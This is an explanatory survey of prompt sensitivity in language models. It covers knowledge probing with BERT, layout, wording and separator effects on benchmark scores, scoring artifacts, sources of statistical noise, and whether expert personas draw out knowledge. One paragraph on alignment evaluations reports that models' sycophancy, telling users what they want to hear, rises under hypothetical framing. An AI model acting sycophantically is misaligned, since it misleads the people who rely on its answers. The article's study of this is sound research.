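# Prompt sensitivity in language models, and whether some of their knowledge appears only under particular personas or framings

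## What it means for a model to know something and to be asked for it

Prompt sensitivity is the tendency of a language model to answer differently, or with different accuracy, when the prompt changes but the task does not. This makes it harder to establish what a model knows. The usual method is to ask the model questions and count the right answers, but a wrong answer can mean either that the model lacks the fact or that the question was a poor way of getting at it. Researchers call any method of getting a model to show what it can do "elicitation", whether it uses prompting or further training. Much of the dispute over what models know is about whether the elicitation was any good.

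### From prompt to answer

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The prompt is all the text it gets before it answers, including any part the user never sees. From the prompt the network computes a vector of numbers, h, and from that vector a score for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function exponentiates the scores and divides each by their sum, which turns them into probabilities. As Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues wrote it in *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (2019), the probability of the token at position t, given everything before it, is

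p(w_t | w_{t−1}, …, w_1) = softmax(W h_t + b)

where training sets the values of W and b. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens.

At this point the model has produced a probability distribution over possible next tokens. Software around the model picks one token, appends it to the text and runs the network again, repeating until the reply is complete. Sampling means picking at random in proportion to the probabilities. Temperature, a number that divides the scores before the softmax, controls how strongly the pick favours the most likely token. Suppose two tokens have probabilities of 60% and 40% at a temperature of 1. At 0.5 these become about 69% and 31%, and at 2 about 55% and 45%. At a temperature of zero the software always takes the most likely token, which practitioners call greedy decoding. A single sampled reply is therefore only one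 of the replies that the same prompt could produce.

The kind of prompt that works depends on the model. A base model has only learned to continue text. It will probably complete an unfinished sentence about the capital of Australia with Canberra, but it may follow a bare question with more questions, as an exam paper would. A chat model has had further training to follow instructions and converse. Whoever deploys it often puts a system prompt ahead of the user's message. *Prompting Science Report 1* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025) used the system prompt "You are a very intelligent assistant, who follows instructions directly." This is close to a persona, a character the prompt assigns to the model. A user description tells the model about the person asking, such as their job or beliefs. Framing is the broad term for the setting of a question, covering its format, language, direction,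 surrounding text and persona. Many recent models also produce thinking, text that works towards an answer before giving it.

Prompts can also contain worked examples, a few completed cases of the task before the real one. Because these don't change the model's weights, Terra Blevins argued in The Gradient's *What Do LLMs Know About Linguistics?* that almost all the knowledge a model shows this way must already have been inside it. Her experiments complicate this a little. She had GPT-NeoX, an older open model, label parts of speech from examples. When she shuffled the labels in the examples, accuracy fell sharply, and the model's errors were often the real labels, which it had learned in training. When she replaced the labels with arbitrary integers, accuracy fell much less, so the model was also getting information from the examples. Since a prompt can supply information as well as retrieve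 it, anyone who claims that a prompt "unlocked" a fact has to rule out that the prompt supplied it.

### Fill in the blank

Petroni and colleagues measured how many facts a language model knows. By their definition, a model knows a fact if it can predict the missing word in a sentence expressing it, such as "Dante was born in ___". They tested BERT, a pair of Google models with 110 million and 340 million parameters, tiny by current standards. BERT fills a gap using the words on both sides of it, whereas the models described above predict each word from the words before it. The largest test set held 34,039 facts across 41 relations, such as place of death and official language. Each relation had one handwritten prompt template, a fixed sentence into which they inserted each subject. The smaller model's top guess was right 31.1% of the time and the larger model's 32.3%. Always giving the most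 common answer for each relation would have scored about 22%.

The definition is too strict in some cases. For the composer Francesco Bartolomeo Conti, the larger BERT gave Rome and Florence probabilities of about 17% each, with Rome slightly ahead. The correct answer is Florence, so the model scored zero on that fact. Across the set, the right word was among BERT's top ten guesses around 60% of the time. In other cases the definition seems too lenient, because a model can learn that two names tend to occur together without learning anything we would call the fact. Petroni and colleagues raised this concern themselves.

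They also noticed that for some relations, certain templates worked better than others. They concluded that their scores were a lower bound on what the models knew, an idea that has shaped the subject since. They compared the models to an ordinary database. If a database stores employment under "works-for" and someone queries "is-working-for", it returns nothing, but that doesn't mean it has no employment records.

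Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *How Can We Know What Language Models Know?*, tried to raise the lower bound on what a model knows without changing the model. For each relation they collected up to 40 alternative templates, some from Wikipedia sentences that mention both subject and object, others by translating a template into German and back. With "DirectX is developed by ___", BERT put Intel first at about 35% and Microsoft, the right answer, at 11%. With "DirectX is created by ___", Microsoft came first, 10.8% to 10.0%. Replacing "is affiliated with the ___ religion" with "who converted to ___" raised accuracy on that relation by 60 points, and changing "plays in ___ position" to "plays at ___ position" raised it by 23.

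| Method | BERT-base | BERT-large |
|---|---|---|
| Commonest answer every time | 22.0% | 22.0% |
| Original handwritten template | 31.1% | 32.3% |
| Best single new template per relation | 34.1% | 39.4% |
| Weighted combination of templates | 39.6% | 43.9% |
| Right under at least one template | 52.6% | 56.1% |

The researchers chose templates and weights on a separate set of facts, so the gains do not come from picking whichever ones scored best on the test. Weights tuned on the larger BERT also worked on the smaller one, slightly better than the smaller model's own weights.

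If a model produces a fact under one prompt because it has the fact, its failures under other prompts don't show that it lacks it. The lower-bound argument is therefore sound only when the correct answer isn't a lucky guess. Trying more prompts can only raise the number of facts a model gets right at least once, but it also raises the number of lucky guesses. Forty independent guesses among ten answers would include the right one more than 98% of the time. BERT's guesses under different templates were far from independent, so the inflation is smaller than that, but the bottom row of the table is still not a reliable count of what BERT knew. The weighted scores may reflect the same problem. When Jiang and colleagues gave each distinct answer equal weight, which cuts the score for always naming the most common answer to 2.2%, the gain for BERT-base shrank from 8.5 points to 3.8. Some of the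 improvement probably came from templates that pushed the model towards common answers, but not all of it, because the gains survived on a harder set from which other researchers had removed facts that a model could guess from the names alone.

Later work searched for prompts more extensively, which raised the same doubt. *Factual Probing Is [MASK]* (2021) describes a method, AutoPrompt, that starts from a row of blank tokens and replaces them one at a time with whichever tokens most raise the probability of the right answers on 1,000 training facts per relation. A prompt fitted that closely can encode which answers are common. Other work put relevant passages before the question, and *How to Query Language Models?* (2021) reports that this significantly improved BERT's scores. But a relevant passage may contain the answer, in which case the test partly measures reading comprehension.

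### Four claims that sound alike

People cite results like these for conclusions of very different strength. At least four are in circulation, and each needs its own evidence.

1. *Answers vary with the prompt.* To show this, put one question many times under each of two prompts and find a gap larger than repeated runs of a single prompt produce.
2. *Average accuracy varies with the prompt.* This takes a large set of questions, the same set under both prompts, and a difference in the total that exceeds the noise.
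3. *Some facts appear only under some framings.* Here the evidence has to go fact by fact. The model must fail under a wide range of ordinary prompts and succeed, well above the rate of guessing, under a framing that neither contains the answer nor narrows the choice.
4. *No single prompt recovers everything.* The best single prompt, chosen on separate questions, must fall short of what several prompts recover between them, after a discount for luck, and attempts to merge those prompts into one must also fail.

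Rewording a prompt can greatly change a model's accuracy on single questions but barely change its overall score, because the effects can mostly cancel out across questions. Meincke and colleagues asked GPT-4o 198 PhD-level multiple-choice science questions, 100 times each per prompt, opening with either "Please answer the following question" or "I order you to answer the following question". Accuracy differed between the two openings by 61 percentage points on one question, and by 63 points in the opposite direction on another. But the share of questions that GPT-4o got right in most of its trials differed by only four points, a gap the researchers could not distinguish from zero. The smaller GPT-4o mini did show a gap on that measure, of 6.6 points.

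A prompt can also change a model's accuracy without bringing out any new facts. In the same experiment, when the instruction on how to format the answer was removed, the share of questions that GPT-4o got right on all 100 tries fell by 8.6 percentage points, but the share it got right on most tries hardly changed. The format instruction seems to have made GPT-4o more consistent on questions it could mostly answer anyway, which is not evidence that it knows facts it can give only under one prompt.

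It is hard to show that a model's knowledge appears only under particular framings, because a model that fails under one ordinary prompt may succeed under another. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) reports that some small models failed multiple-choice questions they had already answered correctly in open form. The researchers attributed this to the models' poor grasp of the multiple-choice task, and they switched to prompts with five worked examples to remove the problem. Even a model that gets zero correct in 25 tries could still have a true success rate of about 11%. Two stricter cases need their own definitions. The first is facts that a model can complete in their original context but not recall when asked. The second is hidden knowledge, which researchers can measure in a model's internal states but not in its output probabilities.

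Even if some facts do appear only under particular framings, a universal prompt, one fixed text that gets the best performance from a model on every task and question, could still exist. One long prompt might tell the model to try several framings before answering. The gap between 39.4% and 56.1% for BERT-large is suggestive, but it compares templates that Jiang and colleagues happened to generate, and it counts answers that were correct by luck.

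### Noise that looks like a prompt effect

Suppose a model gets a question right 60% of the time, whatever the wording, and someone tries two wordings 25 times each. The standard error for each wording, the typical distance between the observed rate and the true one, is √(p(1−p)/n) = √(0.6 × 0.4 / 25), or about 10 percentage points. Say the model gets 15 right with the first wording (60%) and 18 with the second (72%). That 12-point difference is smaller than its standard error of about 13 points, and two batches run on the same prompt would differ by three or more correct answers nearly half the time. Detecting a real change from 60% to 72% four times in five, at the usual 5% significance threshold, takes roughly 240 trials per wording. The 61-point gap that Meincke and colleagues found, with 100 trials on each side, is far larger than chance would produce.

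Setting the temperature to zero doesn't avoid this. Messing pointed out in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) that greedy decoding conceals a model's uncertainty, because it picks the top token even when the probabilities are spread almost evenly. A shift from 51–49 to 49–51 then reverses the answer. The output also isn't fully repeatable, because parallel hardware and request batching slightly change the arithmetic from run to run. Meincke and colleagues ran all their trials at zero and still got varying answers.

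When a test has many questions, the choice of questions is a second source of error. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, splits the total variance of a score into prediction variance (different answers to one question) and data variance (a different draw of questions would have been easier or harder). If one model gets 50 of 100 true-or-false questions right and another gets 52, the second is not reliably better, even if each model gives the same answers every time, because the draw of questions could shift a score by about five either way. Repeating trials reduces only the prediction variance, but using the same questions for both models helps with the data variance. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, Wang estimates that pairing the questions and averaging repeated answers together cut the smallest detectable difference between two typical models from 11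 points to between 2 and 4. The same arithmetic should hold for one model under two prompts.

However, asking one question repeatedly does not provide new evidence about how a model answers others. One answer to each of a thousand questions gives a much better estimate of general accuracy than a hundred answers to each of ten. *evalci* (2026), which describes software for such comparisons, notes that standard errors that account for this can be more than three times as large as those that don't. It also notes that, with sampling on, two runs of the same model can differ by more than the reported gap between two models.

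How much of the variation is noise depends on what one measures. Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, asked 12 models for uses of a plastic bottle, running each of 10 prompts 100 times on each model. The prompt accounted for 36% of the variance in how original the ideas were, and repeated runs of one model on one prompt accounted for 11%. For the number of ideas, the prompt accounted for 4% and repeated runs for 34%. With only one run per prompt, a researcher could not have told how much of the variation came from the prompt and how much was noise.

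Searching for a good prompt makes the problem worse. If twenty wordings of the question with the 60% success rate are each tried 25 times, and the wording makes no difference, the best one will still score around 78% on average. Only a fresh set of trials can show that its advantage was due to chance, and comparisons that run each prompt once lack this check. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) altered the questions of several standard tests and ran each version once, so it describes the share of variance it attributes to prompts as an upper bound.

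## The same question in different words and formats

In 2023 and 2024, researchers showed that trivial changes to a prompt could change a model's accuracy on standard tests by tens of percentage points. In September 2025, one study traced much of that variation to how researchers score answers, and another found that changing a single character produced gaps of up to 46 points. The two results conflict less than they appear to, because the studies tested different kinds of change and scored and summarised the results differently.

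### Layout and wording

In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) varied only the layout of the prompt. Each template was a row of fields, with a label such as "Passage", a separator such as a colon, and a slot for text. They wrote rules for which separators, spaces, capitals and numbering styles could replace one another. For each of 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks, they drew ten layouts at random and kept the worked examples fixed. The median gap between the best and worst accuracy was 7.5 percentage points. For LLaMA-2-13B, an open model from Meta, the gap reached 76 points on one task.

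In another task the model had to read a short passage and say whether the stereotype in it concerned gender, profession, race or religion. These two layouts differ by two colons:

| | With colons | Without colons |
|---|---|---|
| Layout | passage:{text} (new line) answer:{label} | passage {text} (new line) answer {label} |
| Accuracy when ranking the permitted labels | 4.3% | 82.6% |
| Accuracy when matching the start of the reply | 61.2% | 33.2% |

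The first scoring method compares the probabilities the model gives to the four permitted labels and takes the highest as its answer. The second lets the model write freely and checks whether the reply begins with the right label. Removing the colons raised accuracy by 78 points under one method and lowered it by 28 under the other, so neither layout is clearly better at bringing out what the model knows. The 4.3% accuracy is also far below the 25% expected from random guessing among four labels, so the colons probably pushed the model towards particular wrong labels rather than simply making it lose track of the task.

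Good layouts didn't carry over well between models. When one layout beat another on one model, it also did so on a second model 56% to 61% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Small improvements didn't reliably lead to a good layout either. When Sclar and colleagues changed layouts in two successive steps, accuracy moved in the same direction both times in about a third of cases, which is what a random order would produce.

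Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024), in *State of What Art?*, changed the wording of the instructions. For most tasks GPT-3.5 wrote the paraphrases, more than 200 per task on average, and people then removed any that had changed the task. The study covered 20 models, 39 tasks and about 6.5 million answers. Its main concern was whether a different wording would change which model came out best. To measure this, the researchers ranked the models under each template and computed Kendall's W:

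W = 12 Σ(R_i − R̄)² / (m²(n³ − n))

Here m is the number of templates, n the number of models, R_i the sum of model i's ranks across the templates, and R̄ the average of those sums. W is 1 if every template gives the same ranking and close to 0 if the rankings show no agreement. On ten simple word tasks, such as writing a word without a given letter, W ranged from 0.27 to 0.54. On 15 harder tasks it ranged from 0.63 to 0.87. Even on one of these harder tasks, the model T0pp ranked first under one wording and ninth under another.

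Changing a single word could greatly change a model's accuracy. When "Write a word that excludes the letter" became "Write a word that lacks the letter", the accuracy of Flan-T5-XL, an open Google model, rose from 19% to 81%, while that of the smaller Flan-T5-large fell from 54% to 12%. The accuracies reported for this task are all multiples of 1/26, so there was probably one question per letter of the alphabet, which would give each figure a standard error of up to 10 points. The researchers also picked these examples because the gaps were large, but noise of that size would not produce a gap of 62 points.

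Some prompts treated as equivalent differ slightly in meaning. The older OpenAI model text-davinci-002 scored 8% on questions of the form "Which word is a rhyme for X, Y or Z?" and 85% when a colon replaced the comma after X. With the comma, X, Y and Z can be read as a list of three words, which might make a person hesitate too.

### How much of this comes from the scoring

Mizrahi and colleagues marked answers by exact text match on some tasks and with a test's official script on others. On a rhyming task, Falcon-7B and Vicuna-13B got 74% right under their best template but averaged 17% and 15% across all templates. Across the word tasks, models built on LLaMA scored below 5% on many paraphrases. It seems unlikely that a model can rhyme under one wording but barely at all under most others, so part of the gap may come from replies in a form the script didn't recognise.

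Sclar and colleagues found direct evidence of this. When they scored replies by matching the start of each one, they also counted how often the model gave any permitted answer, right or wrong. For the Falcon models, that share had a correlation of more than 0.93 with accuracy, so bad layouts lowered accuracy mostly by stopping the model from giving a permitted answer. For the LLaMA-2 models, the correlation was between 0.64 and 0.76. The median spread in accuracy across layouts was also larger under this scoring method, between 12 and 28 points depending on the model.

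In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested the scoring explanation directly by running seven models under 12 templates on six tests and scoring the results in two ways. Four were open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters (Llama-3.1, Qwen2, Gemma-2 and Ministral), and three were commercial (GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash). The templates differed in their instructions, whether the options were labelled with letters or numbers, and how they asked for the reply.

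For the multiple-choice tests, the rigid method compared the probabilities of the answer options. This can misjudge a model that knows the answer. One template asked for a reply in the form "I have chosen option [choice]". A model that follows this instruction will start with "I", so the probabilities of the options at that point may be a poor guide to which one it would choose. For the stories in NarrativeQA, the rigid method counted shared words, which gave "Fifty years" only half marks against a reference answer of "50 years".

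The alternative was to give another model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, the question, the correct answer and the reply, and have it judge whether the two answers matched. Under rigid scoring, Gemma-2's accuracy on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. With the judge, the standard deviation was 0.5 points. Two of the other three open models also became much steadier, and the third, Qwen2, was already fairly stable under rigid scoring.

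The models' rankings also became steadier. Hua and colleagues compared them using Spearman's rank correlation, ρ = 1 − 6Σd²/(K(K² − 1)), where K is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's ranks under two templates. With four models, swapping two neighbours lowers ρ from 1 to 0.8. The table gives the average ρ over all pairs of templates. Its last column comes from a separate check by human markers.

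| Test | Rigid scoring | Judge, same models | Judge, all seven models | Questions with the same verdict under all 12 templates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 86% |
| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.94 | 80% |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 52% |
| NarrativeQA | 0.59 | 0.87 | – | 66% |
| MATH | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 68% |
| SimpleQA | – | – | 0.81 | 88% |

The third column is the fair comparison. For the three multiple-choice tests, rigid scoring covered only the four open models. The jump from 0.15 to 0.90 on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, therefore comes partly from adding three commercial models. If those are clearly stronger, they will rank above the open ones under almost any template. Among the original four, the correlation rose only to 0.50. The improvement on ARC-Challenge is clearly real, since a correlation of 0.92 would result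 if 40% of template pairs differed only by swapping two adjacent models in the ranking and the rest matched.

Results on MATH, a set of competition problems, suggest that a judge isn't always necessary. Its rigid scorer simplifies expressions and recognises equivalent ones, and it gave rankings as stable as the judge's. The steadier results didn't depend on the choice of judge, since GPT-4o-mini gave almost the same averages on ARC-Challenge. They also held for an older model, Llama-2-7B-Chat from 2023. Switching to a judge cut its standard deviation from 0.14 to 0.02 and raised its average accuracy from 37% to 56%, because rigid scoring had marked many correct answers wrong.

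### Single answers still change

To check the judge, three students marked one model's answers to 50 questions from each test under all 12 templates. Their verdicts mostly matched the judge's. For 73% of the questions, the model was either right under every template or wrong under every template. On GPQA Diamond, the hardest test, this was true of only 52%, and the model answered the other 48% correctly under some templates and incorrectly under others. Hua and colleagues concluded that templates have a minimal impact on correctness, which fairly describes the averages but not the results for individual GPQA Diamond questions.

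Agreement across 12 templates is a demanding standard, though. If a model knew every answer but slipped independently 5% of the time, it would be right under all 12 templates on only 54% of questions. A better measure is how often two templates disagree, and a bound on this follows from the reported agreement statistic, Fleiss's kappa:

κ = (P − P_e) / (1 − P_e)

P is the share of template pairs that give the same verdict, averaged over questions, and P_e is the share expected by chance. With only two verdicts, 1 − P_e is at most one half, so the share of pairs that disagree is at most (1 − κ)/2. On GPQA Diamond, κ was 0.67, so two templates gave different verdicts on at most about 16% of questions on average. For the six tests combined, κ was 0.81 and the limit is about 9%.

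An earlier paper, *ProSA* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), argued for measuring sensitivity question by question. Its score for each question is the average difference in correctness across all pairs of prompts, and the overall score is the average over all questions. If a model answers a question correctly under nine prompts and wrongly under three, 27 of the 66 pairs disagree and the question scores 0.41. *ProSA* generally counts a model as robust if its overall score is below 0.1. By that standard, the answers in the human check were robust overall but perhaps not on GPQA Diamond.

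Some of this disagreement may be random variation between runs, since Hua and colleagues ran each template only once. The rest comes from the template itself, which can help on one question and hurt on another.

### One character between examples

*A single character can make or break your LLM evals* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) provides the main evidence that format still matters. The study changed only the character between worked examples in test prompts, trying 30 punctuation marks and symbols. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of academic subjects, the gap between the best and worst separator was 18.3 points for Llama-3.1-8B, 23.5 for Qwen2.5-7B and 29.4 for Gemma-2-9B. Any of the three models could rank first, depending on the separator. GPT-4o scored 78.6% with "@" and 33.0% with "?".

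Gemma-2-9B is also the model whose accuracy on ARC-Challenge hardly changed across 12 templates once a judge scored it, so the model cannot explain the difference between the two studies. Part of the difference comes from the statistic. Su and colleagues reported the range between the highest and lowest scores, which grows with the number of variants tried. If scores follow a bell curve, the expected range is about 3.3 standard deviations with 12 variants and 4.1 with 30. A single outlying separator can also account for most of the range. GPT-4o averaged 69.3% across the separators, with a standard deviation of 8.8 points, which implies that the question mark alone accounts for more than half of the variance. Without it, the standard deviation would be about 6 points. That is still a large effect for a change that should not matter, but someone who picked a separator at random would rarely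 see a gap of 46 points.

The examples themselves probably explain more. The multiple-choice templates in *Flaw or Artifact?* contained no worked examples, so separators between examples could not have affected the results. Zhuo and colleagues varied the instructions and found that adding examples made models less sensitive to the prompt, with the largest gain from the first one. Sclar and colleagues varied the layout of the examples too, and found that large spreads remained with five examples. The likely explanation for these seemingly contradictory findings is that examples show the model what kind of answer to give, so the wording of the instruction matters less, but the layout of the examples can also mislead the model.

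If so, a bad separator may lower scores because the model fails to identify where one example ends and the next begins. Consistent with this, naming the separator in the prompt raised Qwen2.5-7B's MMLU score by 14.2 points. On a task where the model had to look up entries in the examples, good separators were also associated with more attention to the relevant words (attention is the mechanism by which a transformer weighs earlier tokens). A score of 33% is also close to the 25% that guessing would give, and GPT-4o plainly knew more than that. It's less clear how much of the gap a judge would remove, because the researchers used evaluation code from a public leaderboard, and some low scores might reflect correct answers in an unexpected form.

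Larger models are not reliably less sensitive to prompt changes. With 320 layouts per task, Sclar and colleagues found a median spread of 17.1 points for LLaMA-2-70B and 6.4 points for GPT-3.5, though they had to score the two models differently. Zhuo and colleagues found that Llama3-70B was the least sensitive model they tested, but that three Qwen1.5 models of very different sizes were about equally sensitive. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, Su and colleagues found that the gap between separators was 40 points for Llama-3.1-70B and 29 for the 8B version. The newest model in any of these comparisons dates from April 2025, so they are weak evidence of how sensitive the strongest models of 2026 are.

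Sensitivity also depends on the task. Qwen1.5-14B was robust on CommonsenseQA but the most sensitive of all the models on MATH. At least one experiment on plain fact recall found no effect of phrasing.

### Rewording in 2026

More recent studies have moved towards the kinds of variation that real users produce, such as one doctor writing "shortness of breath" and another "dyspnea". Alkaeed (2026), in *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare*, reworded questions from MedMCQA, a set of medical exam questions, and put them to GPT-3.5, Llama 3 and several medical models. He reports that the models mostly handled synonyms but often failed when the sentence structure changed. One question described a 72-year-old smoker with symptoms of chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. The model still gave the right diagnosis when the question used synonyms, though not in the required format, but it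 diagnosed fluid on the lungs when the sentences were rearranged.

A scorer that required the exact format would have marked both replies wrong, although only the second contained a medical error. The study is weak evidence about current systems because its models are old. Its method for choosing synonyms also accepted some words that are not synonyms, such as "stethoscope" for "auscultation", which means listening to the body.

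In *Beyond Prompt Engineering*, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2026) took 12,000 instructions for tasks such as coding, creative writing and mathematics, and had one model write ten new versions of each. A second model, Qwen-plus, answered all 132,000 prompts, including the originals, and a third scored the answers from 1 to 100 for accuracy, relevance and other qualities. Scores varied less between versions of an instruction when their average was higher. A straight line relating the average to the standard deviation explained 70% of the variation, and the researchers call this relationship a scaling law.

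Some of that relationship is arithmetic. Suppose ten versions of an instruction score 93 and the eleventh scores 49. That failure lowers the average to 89 and raises the standard deviation from zero to about 13. Easy instructions also tend to score well regardless of wording. Not all the versions kept the original meaning, since some were deliberately given irrelevant background, vague qualifications or typing errors. The variation therefore reflects both rewording and making the prompt worse, plus any noise from the answering model and the judge.

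The most robust instructions tended to contain technical terms and to say explicitly what to do. Having a program rewrite prompts along these lines reduced the variation in scores on coding tasks by 40.7%, with no loss in average quality. For example, "Check the inputs" became "Validate function parameters". The new wording is clearer, but writing it required deciding what the user meant, so the gain doesn't show that rewording drew out knowledge the model could not otherwise express.

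Alignment evaluations, which test for traits such as honesty or sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), have the same problem. If a model becomes more sycophantic when a question is framed as a hypothetical, the cause could be the hypothetical framing or just the change in wording. To tell which, researchers need to run the original prompt repeatedly and test some neutral rewordings as a control. Early data of this kind from 2026 are noisy. Most models' sycophancy scores varied more between wordings than between repeated runs, and hypothetical framing tended to raise them. The other traits and kinds of rewording showed no clear pattern, and more capable models were not consistently more stable.

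### Why a small change can move an answer

Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, offer a mathematical account of why two prompts with the same meaning can get different answers. A network builds up its vector for a prompt layer by layer. Let h₀ and h₁ be the vectors for two wordings at some layer, and let y be the correct next token. The log probability of y is a smooth function of the vector, so for small differences a first-order Taylor expansion, which replaces the curve with its tangent, gives

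log p(y | h₁) − log p(y | h₀) ≈ ∇log p(y | h₀) · (h₁ − h₀)

The gradient, ∇log p, records how quickly the log probability changes in each direction. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a dot product is never larger than the product of the two vectors' lengths, so

|log p(y | h₁) − log p(y | h₀)| ≤ ‖∇log p(y | h₀)‖ × ‖h₁ − h₀‖

holds to the same approximation. As an illustration, if the gradient has length 0.05 and the vectors are 10 apart, the log probability can change by at most 0.5. That multiplies or divides the probability by up to 1.65, so an answer with a probability of 40% could rise to 66% or fall to 24%. Two wordings are certain to get nearly the same answer only if the product is close to zero.

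Liu and Chu measured the gradient and the distance between wordings in models of up to 4 billion parameters, using 12 templates. In Llama-3.2-3B the gradient shrank from layer to layer, but the distance grew from almost nothing to about 70, and the product of the two rose. They contrast this with an image classifier, which moved pictures of the same class closer together through most of its layers. In their view, language models don't bring equivalent prompts together, so nothing guarantees that training on one wording will carry over fully to another. Earlier, Sclar and colleagues could tell ten layouts apart with at least 98% accuracy from LLaMA-2-7B's internal state just before it answered, which suggests that the layout also leaves a clear trace inside the model.

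The account explains why sensitivity is possible better than it explains how much there is. A high upper bound allows a large change in the answer but doesn't guarantee one, because two vectors can be far apart in directions that don't affect the answer. The approximation is also reliable only for small distances, and 70 may not be small. The comparison with the image classifier is uneven too. Liu and Chu scaled the classifier's vectors to length 1 before measuring distances, but apparently not the language model's, since vectors of length 1 can't be 70 apart. Vectors in language models often get longer in later layers, which would increase the distance even if their directions stayed the same. In another experiment, they forced the distance to zero at a chosen layer, and sensitivity fell. That result was almost guaranteed, because the inputs to later layers then differ less.

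A slight shift in probabilities can easily change a model's answer when its top two options are nearly tied. If they have probabilities of 95% and 5%, their log probabilities differ by 2.9, and a slight shift won't change the answer. This fits the finding by Zhuo and colleagues that models are less sensitive to the prompt when they give the correct answer a high probability. It would also explain why answers changed most often on GPQA Diamond, which has the hardest questions.

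## Telling the model that it is an expert

In tests on chat models, expert personas have rarely improved factual accuracy, while personas that imply ignorance have often reduced it. A persona, unlike a colon or a synonym, might affect which knowledge appears in a model's answers, because base models learn by predicting text from a huge number of authors, some of whom know far more than others. Predicting a careless author well means predicting the mistakes too. If a model has learned both the right answer to a question and a popular wrong one, its answer may depend on who seems to be writing. "You are a world-class physicist" could then bring out knowledge that a plain question misses.

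### Predicting the author, mistakes included

The idea can be written as a weighted average over kinds of author, a:

p(y | x) = Σ_a p(a | x) × p(y | x, a)

Here x is the prompt and y an answer. The first factor is the probability that an author of kind a is writing, and the second is the probability that such an author would answer y. Suppose experts get a question right 90% of the time and everyone else 30%. If the prompt suggests a 20% chance of an expert author, the model gives the right answer a probability of 42%. A persona that made an expert 80% likely would raise it to 78%. But if an expert was already 95% likely, the model would start at 87%. A persona that made an expert certain would then add only 3 points, while one that ruled out experts would subtract 57. The formula describes how a good predictor of mixed text would behave, and the network need not compute this sum internally.

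Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, found something like this in Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing programs. They told Codex to write correct code but gave it existing code to continue. When that code contained subtle bugs, such as an off-by-one error, Codex wrote buggier code than it did after high-quality code. They concluded that it could have done better, partly because they believed it could tell when a user wanted correct code. They inferred this ability by assuming that someone could easily train Codex to detect the instruction. They thought confusion caused by the bugs was unlikely to explain much of the difference, because public code is full of such bugs and Codex had seen plenty of them.

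*Inverse Scaling* (2023) gives the same explanation: in the training data, buggy code tends to precede more buggy code, so a model that predicts more bugs is predicting well. Larger versions of Codex wrote more correct code overall, but the gap between their performance on clean and buggy prompts was wider. This fits the idea that larger models are better at inferring what kind of author wrote the prompt, although a gap can also widen because a stronger model's higher score on clean prompts has more room to fall.

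Other results on buggy code have less to do with imitating authors. In *Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs* (2023), four models solved 41% to 55% of problems when they continued clean partial programs, but 0.5% to 3.1% when the partial program contained a potential bug. A model had to detect the bug and work around it to pass. The models often produced the same completions as they had for the clean programs, which suggests that they overlooked the bug rather than imitating a bad programmer. *Model See, Model Do?* (2026) found that code models tended to generate bugs over fixes even though their training data contained more of the fixes, so models don't simply reproduce whatever they saw most.

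### The assistant as a character

Codex continued documents, but most people now use chat models. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) extend the author account to chat models. All three work at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and they credit the idea to earlier writers. In their view, a base model learns to simulate many characters, and further training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. They say that base models can write high-quality code but often don't, because it isn't always the most probable continuation. On this view, further training mostly draws out an ability the model already has. According to *The persona selection model*, Anthropic's version of the paper for general readers, this training promotes replies in which the Assistant is knowledgeable and suppresses those in which it is ineffective.

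Marks and colleagues also distinguish two kinds of error, using the example of a story character who says that water boils at 50°C. The story's author may have given the character this mistake on purpose, or may believe it too. Changing the character would fix the first kind of error but not the second. Marks and colleagues consider the well-known failure to count the Rs in "strawberry" an error of the second kind, since the model itself probably doesn't know the count.

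If this account is right, the default Assistant already resembles the well-informed author in the example above, so an expert persona would improve its answers little, while an ignorant one could make them much worse. Marks and colleagues cite some evidence for this resemblance from Lu and colleagues (2025), who found that models' internal representations of the Assistant are close to those of helpful, professional human characters. But Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of a chat model's behaviour the account explains. They also cite mixed evidence on whether further training only draws out existing abilities. In one study, models struggled to learn unfamiliar encryption schemes, but in another, small models seemed to learn to solve hard chess puzzles from scratch.

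### From early successes to 162 personas

Some early studies reported that role-play prompts improved performance. *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (Hu, Rostami and Thomason, 2026) cites gains reported by Xu and colleagues (2023) and Kong and colleagues (2024) on reasoning without worked examples, and by Salewski and colleagues (2023) on tasks combining images and text. Companies also recommended the technique. *Playing Pretend* (Basil, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025) quotes Google's advice to "assign a role" and an OpenAI example that begins "You are a world-class Python developer."

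However, better reasoning doesn't necessarily mean more knowledge. The prompt "Let's think step by step" also improved models' answers in those years, though it contains no expertise. Assigning a role may have worked partly the same way, by getting the model to write out more of its reasoning.

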